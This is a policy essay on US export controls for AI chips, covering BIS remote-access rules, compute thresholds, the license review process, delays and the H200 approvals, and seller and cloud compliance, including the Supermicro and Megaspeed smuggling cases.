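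The drafters' solution was to regulate the hardware. An exporter needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will supply more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. This requirement looks fairly secure, because BIS has long controlled goods according to how the buyer will use them.

Chips that arrived legally years ago are a harder case. If their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an "in-country transfer" that needs permission, even though the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. BIS has an argument for this, since its regulations count a change in an item's end use as a transfer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the drafters called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".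 But WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS has made things worse for itself by claiming that this requirement always covered chips in a foreign data center where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing. It now advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared to be lawful. The claim doesn't contradict the request for a new statute, because BIS could have needed one to reach smaller customers. But a company that relied on the agency's published advice has a strong complaint about fairness.

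Courts may not decide any of this for years. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the court review that agency rules ordinarily face, so a legal challenge is most likely to come from a company fighting a penalty.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The rule requires a license when a data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the chips added together. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and

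12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 30 percent of their 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about 500 days to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin. The limit allows a good deal of research and ordinary business but not training a leading model in a useful time. It is also strict by recent standards. WilmerHale points out that under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a license.

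Because the limit is a fixed computing speed, fewer chips will be needed to reach it with each new generation. About 300 of Nvidia's B200s already do. This suits the government if it is worried about a danger that doesn't change as chips improve, but if it only wants to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, BIS will sooner or later face pressure to raise the limit.

The drafters also had to decide how to count computing power. The rule combines data centers that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. Data centers with no link between them count separately. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites, which would be poor for training one large model but good for running many copies of a finished one. Computing used only to recommend products or content to users, as in much of online shopping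 and social media, is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS.

### Congress and the defense bill

Congress could end the argument about authority by passing a statute, and it may do so soon. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would stop Nvidia and its rivals from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The White House added provisions on that subject, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. That makes sense, because the administration's own rule on the subject rests on disputed authority.

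The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Chow (2026) described the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The plan also includes the Chip Security Act, on location checks, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

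A bill attached to the defense package can still be dropped in negotiations. The House and Senate each write a version, and then leaders and committee chairs negotiate a common text, usually while the administration and companies lobby for changes. Last year Nvidia led a campaign, with White House backing, that got an earlier Banks bill, the Gain AI Act, removed. It would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Banks told Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

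This year's measures have made more progress. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved all three the day before and was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The leaders had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it.

Aides do much of the detailed, sometimes technical work in such negotiations. An earlier version of the Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in Chinese factories. The negotiated text requires them to get US permission instead. This matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would gradually have put them out of use. An aide who thinks of export controls only as limits on shipments could easily miss the difference. Administration officials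 gave technical feedback on the bill without endorsing it, which shows how much Congress relies on the departments it is trying to bind.

"Blackwell-class" is no easier to define than "advanced" was in 2022, and a mistake in a statute is harder to fix. BIS needed a year to correct its first threshold and could do so alone, while Congress would have to pass another law. But a president can't reverse a statute with an announcement, as Trump did with the restrictions on the H200. An 18-month ban is a sensible compromise, because lawmakers will have to review the numbers before the chips have changed much.

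### Rules based on training compute

The European Union and California have chosen to regulate the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Developers calculate a model's total themselves, since no data sheet lists it, and officials have to judge whether the calculation is honest.

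DeepSeek's V3 shows what that involves. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trained on), and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^25

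That figure, which is well above the EU threshold, is too high because V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the threshold. An official who didn't know this about the model's design would overestimate its compute by a factor of 18.

A good auditor would then check the estimate against the hardware. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. At 30 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the other estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely on the developer's own figures. To check those figures, the auditor would need power records, or bills if the developer rented its chips.

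Deciding what to count can matter as much as the arithmetic. A developer may abandon several runs before one succeeds, use another model to write the training text, or use a lot of compute for training after the first stage. A model whose main run took 9 × 10^24 operations is under the EU threshold, but another 15 percent for later training puts it over. Developers this close to the threshold have an obvious reason to leave things out.

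These jobs require people who have trained models, or at least worked beside those who have. A chip designer who could have spotted the flaw in the 2022 limits might not be much help here. The European Commission's AI Office does this work in Brussels. In California, the attorney general enforces the law, so a state lawyer may have to prove to a judge how many operations a company performed.

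## Deciding license applications

A BIS licensing officer begins the review of an application to export AI chips with the exporter's description of the chips, the names of the companies involved and a statement of what the buyer plans to do. The officer can ask for a visit to the buyer before deciding, but BIS completed only 54 of these checks in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The officer therefore nearly always has to judge the buyer from documents.

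### From filing to decision

BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on license applications, gives a licensing officer nine days for a first check. The officer confirms that the exporter has classified the product correctly, asks for any missing documents, and either decides the case or sends it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite the law it relies on. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection, so one with too few reviewers can lose its chance to object.

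When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, appointed by the commerce secretary, decides after considering the departments' recommendations. Any department that objects can keep appealing, up to the president.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS licensing officer | 9 | 9 |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State, separately | 30 | 39 |
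| Operating Committee | The chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of the objecting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | The head of the objecting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board (the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | The head of the objecting department | 5 | 90 |

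The stages add up to 90 days, the legal limit for deciding an application or referring it to the president. But the count pauses while BIS waits for the exporter to answer questions, for officials to check on the buyer abroad or for a foreign government to give assurances, so an application can lawfully stay open much longer. If BIS misses the deadline, the exporter doesn't automatically get the license.

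Because each appeal needs a very senior signature, the chair's decision is probably final for most ordinary sales. Conditions often make an appeal unnecessary, since a department may accept a sale if the license limits who can use the product. The exporter has to tell the buyer about any conditions that apply to the buyer. If the exporter lied in the application, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, though the chips may already be in China when the lie is discovered.

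### What each specialist adds

An engineer checks whether the chip matches the exporter's description and whether the order fits the stated purpose. For example, ten thousand chips with fast connections between them suit a large training run much better than a retailer's customer-service chatbot.

A regional expert looks at the buyer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes a recent case in which Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design products without a license to a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Someone who knew the university's other names would have seen the problem with an order that would have looked ordinary to an engineer.

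An intelligence analyst can add classified reports that link a buyer to a weapons program or a smuggling network, and can explain how reliable those reports are. BIS may leave such evidence out of its stated reasons for a refusal, so the exporter may never learn why its application failed.

The departments have different concerns. BIS controls AI chips partly for "regional stability", which mainly concerns Defense and State. Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation, where fast computers matter because weapons designers use them for simulations.

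### What the auditors found

In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Export Controls* (2025), a review of BIS licensing. BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. Its Export Administration branch, which handles licensing, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The rough load per position is

24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications a year

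37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications a year

This is an increase of about half, but it is only an indicator. The second figure divides 2023 applications by 2024 positions, 14 of which were vacant. Many people in the branch write rules or classify products, so a licensing officer must handle far more than 174 applications. The mix of work also changed, because BIS took over licensing for certain firearms exports from the State Department in 2020, and an application to export hunting rifles raises different questions from one to sell 50,000 AI chips. GAO noted that BIS's workload figures leave out how long each task takes, and it faulted the agency for having no long-term workforce plan.

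GAO also found that reviewers in other departments can't easily see what BIS knows about a buyer. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments use a classified one that belongs to Defense. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a limited number of staff outside BIS can open. Energy officials told GAO they don't always know when such a report exists, so they may not look for it.

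Some reviewers recommended refusing applications to get more information from BIS, because a disagreement triggers the dispute process, in which BIS shares more of what it has. This worked, but it also sent cases to a committee when a shared folder might have been enough. BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers need. It said that linking the two main systems would help, but that adding the necessary features to the classified one was the Defense Department's job.

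Defense and BIS disagreed more sharply about license conditions. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS hadn't told the Defense reviewers, who discovered the changes while searching old licenses for precedents.

BIS answered that it did impose conditions on two of the seven licenses in the end. For the other five, it said it had followed its own 2014 memorandum on standard license terms. Three of those five had conditions that repeated promises the exporter had already made, and two had conditions about products or uses that weren't part of the sale.

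These conditions may well have been redundant, as BIS said, but repeating a promise can still be useful because the exporter has to pass license conditions on to the buyer, who may never see the promises in the application. Defense officials also said that the leaders of both agencies agreed the memorandum didn't allow BIS to act alone. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the dispute process, but GAO noted that these seven licenses had already been through it. The seven are a tiny share of the tens of thousands of licenses BIS issues each year, and GAO didn't estimate how many similar cases there were.

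Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included sharing information and consulting the other departments before changing their conditions. In December 2025 it told GAO it didn't plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

### Why decisions take longer

On July 29, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick and to Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. She complained that applications took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS had processed only 30,500 of them (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally.

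The 2025 figures come from BIS's annual report for that fiscal year, although they cover the calendar year. BIS gave an average of 60 days for 2024, which Warren didn't mention. If the 2024 figure is right, 22 days of the 24-day increase came before President Trump returned to office. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Warren was still asking BIS for its 2024 annual report.

The average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one that has been open for a year doesn't count. BIS can therefore leave its hardest cases open without raising the average, which may partly explain why some exporters describe much longer delays. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days. Companies that sold mainly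 to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, but the lower figure comes from only seven companies. Industry associations distributed the survey, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so these times aren't typical of all applications.

Bloomberg reported one possible cause in April 2026, in an article reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Several people familiar with BIS said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and earlier under secretaries rarely looked at individual cases. One current and two former BIS employees gave NPR a similar account and blamed a fear of making a wrong decision (WXXI News, *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, 2026).

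Staff losses are another possible cause. Nearly a fifth of the licensing branch had left by April 2026, according to Bloomberg. If BIS had replaced none of them, about 175 people would have handled 30,500 applications, or about 174 each. That is the same load as in 2023, when the average application took 38 days, so having fewer staff can't by itself explain the delay. Lost experience may explain more of it, since at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licenses had left.

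There seems to be no public reply to Warren's letter, but BIS had already defended itself. When Politico published similar criticism earlier that month, BIS called the accounts false and said it no longer rubber-stamped applications, according to *美媒：特朗普政府被批失職 致數千高端晶片流向中國* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. In its annual report, BIS pointed out that 62 days was well within the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15 percent in 2025 and that tighter control had not caused a backlog. None of these replies directly addresses whether Kessler reviews applications personally.

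Kessler's personal review of applications would be a problem even if it were quick. As under secretary, Kessler also decides appeals against refusals, so an exporter would have to appeal a veto to the person who issued it. The other departments can appeal only against a decision, so they cannot appeal while an application is waiting for Kessler's review.

### The H200 decision

Since the presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China ended in January 2026, officers have had to judge each application on its merits. Case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year, but a single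 application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

Some of the conditions are easy to check. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample of the chips before they leave the United States, so the officer doesn't have to take the exporter's word for their speed.

The conditions on supply are much harder to judge. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers. To check this, an officer has to know what a factory such as TSMC's would otherwise have made, and most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell. Shipments to China are also limited to half of what American customers have received. Unless officers count chips that they have approved but that haven't shipped, several applications could each stay within this limit but together exceed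 it.

Then the officer has to judge who will use the chips. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must list the remote customers from China, Russia and several other countries, and explain how the buyer will keep military users out. A cloud company's customers change constantly, so the list may soon be out of date. The data center's location also matters. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for a data center in China, but BIS still presumes it will refuse a license for the same company's data center in Malaysia.

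In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed how officials had used this discretion. From December 2025 through May 2026, Commerce approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had requested for China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000.

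All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved its 150,000 chips, which are 17 percent of the total. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew them and restored them in June.

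Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself prevent a company from buying chips. The January policy excludes "military end users", which BIS defines separately, so officials must have concluded that Tencent wasn't one. Commerce defended its approvals by pointing to the policy's security requirements, but it hasn't explained how officials reached that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how carefully they reviewed Tencent.

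The approved chips have more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which was 660,000 H100-equivalents. But Kessler told the House committee in July that "very few" H200s had been shipped, as Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported. Beijing had been slow to let Chinese companies buy them. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, but it has since stopped shipping them.

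### Speed against scrutiny

Exporters have the strongest case for faster decisions when they sell to allies. Licenses to send chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures in the Bloomberg report. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies said they had lost business because of delays. Most companies that knew how long foreign governments take to decide on licenses gave a figure of 60 days or fewer for American allies.

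BIS's best evidence for tougher scrutiny is that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 from April through December 2025. That change in approvals doesn't justify long waits, because an officer can apply a clear policy of refusal in days. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy, and such a wait gives BIS no new information about the buyer.

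A mistaken approval also does more lasting harm than a late one. A late license can lose a sale, but if BIS approves a sale by mistake, revoking the license won't easily get 75,000 chips back from China. Slow review therefore makes sense for a large sale of H200s, but very little sense for older chips going to Canada. CSIS recommends letting career staff decide more of the routine and low-risk cases, so that senior officials have time for the sensitive ones. That would be a better use of Kessler's time than checking every file, but it would require more technical staff. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Kessler has asked Congress to fund them.

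Members of Congress want both faster decisions and closer scrutiny. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced that April would require BIS to decide applications within 90 days and to give applicants still waiting after 120 days an explanation. *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), from Representative Michael McCaul's office, describes his bill to enforce the presumption of denial for sensitive technology. A June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would make Commerce publish the factors that officers should weigh when applying such a presumption. Publishing the factors could serve both aims, since exporters could see which applications were hopeless before filing, and officers wouldn't have to guess what the under secretary wanted.

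## Checking buyers at chip and server companies

Many sales of AI chips never reach a licensing officer. For years a data center company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, as long as neither it nor its parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country. The seller's own compliance staff did the only check before such a shipment.

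The people who check buyers work for chip designers such as Nvidia, server makers such as Supermicro, and distributors, which buy servers and resell them. In The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a spokesperson said Nvidia sells mainly to well-known partners, including server makers, and relies on them to help it follow the export rules. The company that knows most about the chip therefore often doesn't take the final customer's order.

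### From order to delivery

Compliance staff start by classifying the product. The H100 falls under 3A090 on the US control list and a server built around it falls under 4A090, so a server maker has to be as careful as the chip designer.

Then they trace the buyer's ownership through its shareholders until they reach people, a government or a publicly traded company, and they check every name against the Entity List. Whether the sale needs a license can depend on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

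The order also has to fit the site. In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told the researcher Gregory Allen that Nvidia checked whether customers had enough power to run the chips, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen described the call to the New York Times, whose investigation ran in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, a building with 10 megawatts can run fewer than 8,000 of them. If its owner orders 20,000, staff should ask where the rest are going. The power check won't catch a smuggler who shows the seller a real building with enough power and sends the chips somewhere else.

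BIS calls anything odd in the answers a "red flag". Under BIS guidance quoted in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the seller should then investigate, and if it can't explain the problem but ships anyway, BIS may conclude that it knew the sale was improper. This matters because many export rules apply only to a seller who knows where the goods are going or who will use them. Deliberately ignoring bad news can make a penalty worse. A seller might resolve a red flag with a lease, a power contract or a visit, but not with a salesperson's assurance that the customer is fine.

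If the doubt remains, staff should refuse the sale. US rules require the company to keep its records for five years. A good file includes the reasons for approving a sale, since investigators may ask about them long after the employee who approved it has left. A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS, which usually reduces the penalty. The compliance officer may have to argue for reporting against colleagues who would rather wait to see if anyone notices.

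### Authority over sales

Checking buyers doesn't help if the sales department can ship without permission from compliance staff. The order system should hold goods until compliance staff release them, and a salesperson who disagrees with a hold should have to appeal to someone who doesn't profit from the sale.

That person may be hard to find. One of the three defendants in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case is Yih-Shyan Liaw, a senior vice president and board member. The indictment alleges that Liaw and a sales manager directed a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI accuses the three of forging documents and setting up bogus equipment to pass inventory audits (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026)). Supermicro, which was not indicted, said the alleged conduct broke its own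 policies.

The alleged front company provided 5 percent of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A compliance officer who questioned this customer would have been challenging a board member over that revenue. Compliance staff therefore need access to directors who have no part in the sale, and pay that doesn't depend on it.

They also need enough people. The New York Times investigation found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its trade compliance team. A team that small could cope if server makers did most of the checking well, but the Supermicro case gives reason to doubt that they did. In Loizos's *Where was Nvidia's security team?*, the retired intelligence officer Nicholas Eftimiades says that companies often underfund security teams too, because these teams bring in no revenue.

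### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up a unit in Singapore. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed soon committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although hardly anyone in the industry had heard of its leader. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. A new company with a Chinese origin and a $2 billion order can be legitimate, but it needs a much closer look than an established customer.

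Most of the dates in the table come from three sources. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* summarizes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* sets out the timeline that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the committee on December 3, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* carries Bloomberg's reporting, which is based on trade records and unnamed officials.

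| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US investigators open a case on Megaspeed, and Huang learns of it |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sale list |
| Late summer 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, calls the head of BIS about the investigation |
| November 2025 | Nvidia says Megaspeed's chips are all where they should be; Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 more |
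| November 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

The earliest concern in this record came from the government, which opened the case because of its own monitoring. Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed. The servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Teter then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). It isn't clear from Huang's "us" who at Nvidia raised the concern.

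The boxes were a good reason to stop selling. A server in a box uses no electricity, so the power check can't detect that it is missing, and somebody has to open the box to check. But the investigators' request for records came only a month before the listing and may have mattered just as much. In 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had instead stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity, which began in October 2025.

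Despite the no-sale list, more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after the block, according to the New York Times investigation. The November imports, which Bloomberg valued at $787 million, probably account for most of it. Megaspeed bought Nvidia's chips through server makers, so the list could work only if those companies followed it too. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status that Nvidia usually withdraws when it ends a business relationship.

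Nvidia also kept vouching for Megaspeed. It visited the customer's equipment at 12 sites and sent BIS the inventory that fell 50,000 chips short of trade records. Two of the eight data center operators on Nvidia's list said they had no Megaspeed hardware. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses but wouldn't say how many chips were there. Staff who start with the serial numbers of everything sold and search until they find each item would discover such a gap themselves.

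Huang says he learned of the June 2025 no-sale listing "sometime later" but can't recall when, and that he didn't hear how Teter reached the decision until the week of the hearing. Business Today's *Nvidia legal chief says Jensen Huang weighed China role for Alice Huang* reports that he also couldn't tell House members how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. In November 2025, he had said publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion. He told senators that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

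Huang also had a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, a conflict of interest that he did not report to Nvidia's board. He testified that Nvidia's business team handled the account, and Teter told lawmakers that he didn't know of the relationship (CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*). Even if the relationship didn't affect any sale, the board lost the chance to remove him from decisions about Megaspeed.

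At the hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. But Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed did so. The Justice Department is investigating and has sent Nvidia subpoenas, although a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the department doesn't regard Nvidia as a target (WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). Megaspeed denies diverting any chips and says Singapore closed its own investigation without acting against the company.

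### The new posts at Nvidia

Lawmakers couldn't establish who had been in charge of compliance at Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks said in Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* that Huang had named Teter, but Teter said it wasn't really him. Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge". This may be too strong, since the Republican Brian Mast, who chairs the committee Meeks sits on, said that Teter knew the answers to all their questions.

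Teter had too many roles. A general counsel defends the company, and Teter was doing that when he called BIS about an investigation into a customer he had blocked. Nvidia says it contacts officials to answer questions, share what it has found and ask for guidance. According to the House committee's summary, Teter also joined a call with US agencies to pass on Chinese buyers' views on the proposed terms for H200 sales. An executive who speaks for customers to the government is badly placed to judge whether they are honest.

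Nvidia responded in November 2026. During the 11 days when Huang was out of office, it announced a board committee on national security and export control, whose three directors will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. On November 30 it gave details of two further posts, described in Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*. A chief compliance officer will be responsible for all compliance, including export controls. A vice president of global intelligence will lead a team with government experience, whose work will include assessing risks from customers. Huang presented all three changes to the Senate in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

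With a chief compliance officer in place, Huang and Teter could not have pointed to each other as the person responsible. An intelligence team could have examined 7Road's role in 2023, when a refusal would have prevented everything that followed. Staff with doubts about a customer close to the chief executive could have taken them to the committee. But the committee could not have acted on a conflict of interest that nobody reported, and a committee that meets quarterly could easily have missed $787 million worth of chips arriving in a single month.

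By June 2025, Nvidia had already decided not to sell to Megaspeed, but it needed a way to make server makers act on that decision. A new executive could arrange this, but only with the power to cut off a server maker that didn't comply. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and to make specialist cloud companies abroad use Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating chips. The software can't locate a server that is still in its box, so the site visits will matter more in a case like this one.

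The weakest part of the plan is who the compliance chief reports to. Nvidia first said the new officer would report to a committee of the board, then changed this to Huang and the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*, the corporate adviser Adrian Balfour says that reporting to both is normal and that what matters is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. If Huang had held those powers in 2025, an officer with doubts about Megaspeed would have depended on the one executive with an undisclosed tie to it. The directors could fix this by keeping those powers for themselves.

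### Why sellers look away, and what might stop them

Before delivery, nobody outside the buyer knows more about a sale than the seller, who has the order, the ownership papers and the address. But the seller also has a financial incentive to complete the sale. When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by refusing a suspicious buyer because it can sell the chips to someone else, but the salesperson who found the buyer still loses the deal. A server maker could lose more, since the customer can take the same order to a competitor.

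Larger penalties would change the calculation for the company. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction. If a seller keeps a share *m* of the price as profit and has a probability *p* of paying the full fine, an illegal sale is profitable on average when

*m* > 2 × *p*

A chip designer that keeps 70 percent of the price would profit unless the chance of a full fine was at least 35 percent. For a server maker that keeps 10 percent, a 5 percent chance cancels the gain. Epoch AI assumed that only about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, and few of those cases would end in a maximum fine for the designer. The formula leaves out prison and the loss of export rights, which probably frighten executives more than fines do. It also overstates a designer's gain when the designer could sell the same chips to an honest customer.

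Fines also depend heavily on what the seller knew, so a company can reduce its risk by asking fewer questions. Investigators then have to prove that it avoided the answers deliberately. Daniel Newman, who runs the analysis firm Futurum Group, told the New York Times that "checking the box was sufficient" in the industry and that regulators should say exactly what they want. His complaint is fair, though BIS had already told sellers to investigate anything abnormal. Requiring sellers to match serial numbers to sites for every large order would reduce disputes over what they should have checked.

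Outside auditors could check whether a company does this. In her June 2026 letter, Warren asked Nvidia's audit committee whether it had ever used outside auditors to review export compliance. The alleged use of fake equipment at Supermicro shows that an announced visit may prove little. An auditor should arrive without warning, choose which boxes to open and read the serial numbers from the machines. If the seller picks and pays the auditor, some of the original conflict of interest remains, so it would be better for BIS to choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the seller.

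Sellers reply that they can't follow goods through several resales. Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", and he added in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. He is right about a server that passes through three owners who seem honest before it disappears, because Nvidia can't search the warehouses of companies it doesn't deal with, and smugglers will readily sign contracts that forbid resale.

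The argument is much less convincing for Megaspeed, whose sites Nvidia visited and whose boxes it asked to open. It also doesn't excuse Supermicro if the front company was its direct customer. Nvidia can also put pressure on companies further down the chain. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A sensible rule would hold a seller strictly responsible for checking its direct buyers and any large data center it has the right to inspect. For later resales, the rule could require each reseller to name the next buyer and the seller to report missing chips to BIS. BIS can ask foreign authorities to search places that Nvidia can't.

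## Overseeing rented computing at cloud providers

A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center without receiving any hardware. The servers crossed the border once, perhaps a year earlier, when they were shipped to the data center's owner. Customs officers saw that shipment, and a licensing officer may have read the owner's plans for the servers, but neither will see who logs in afterwards. The owner can give a new customer access to 500 chips in an afternoon.

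For a long time, the owner of rented computers did not have to tell anyone about the rental. BIS advised in January 2009 that export rules did not cover rented computing and repeated that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Someone at the cloud provider therefore has to do the checking that customs and licensing officers do for a shipment.

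### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing on a large scale should check their customers as banks do, and Microsoft made a similar proposal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) built on this and proposed four functions for providers.

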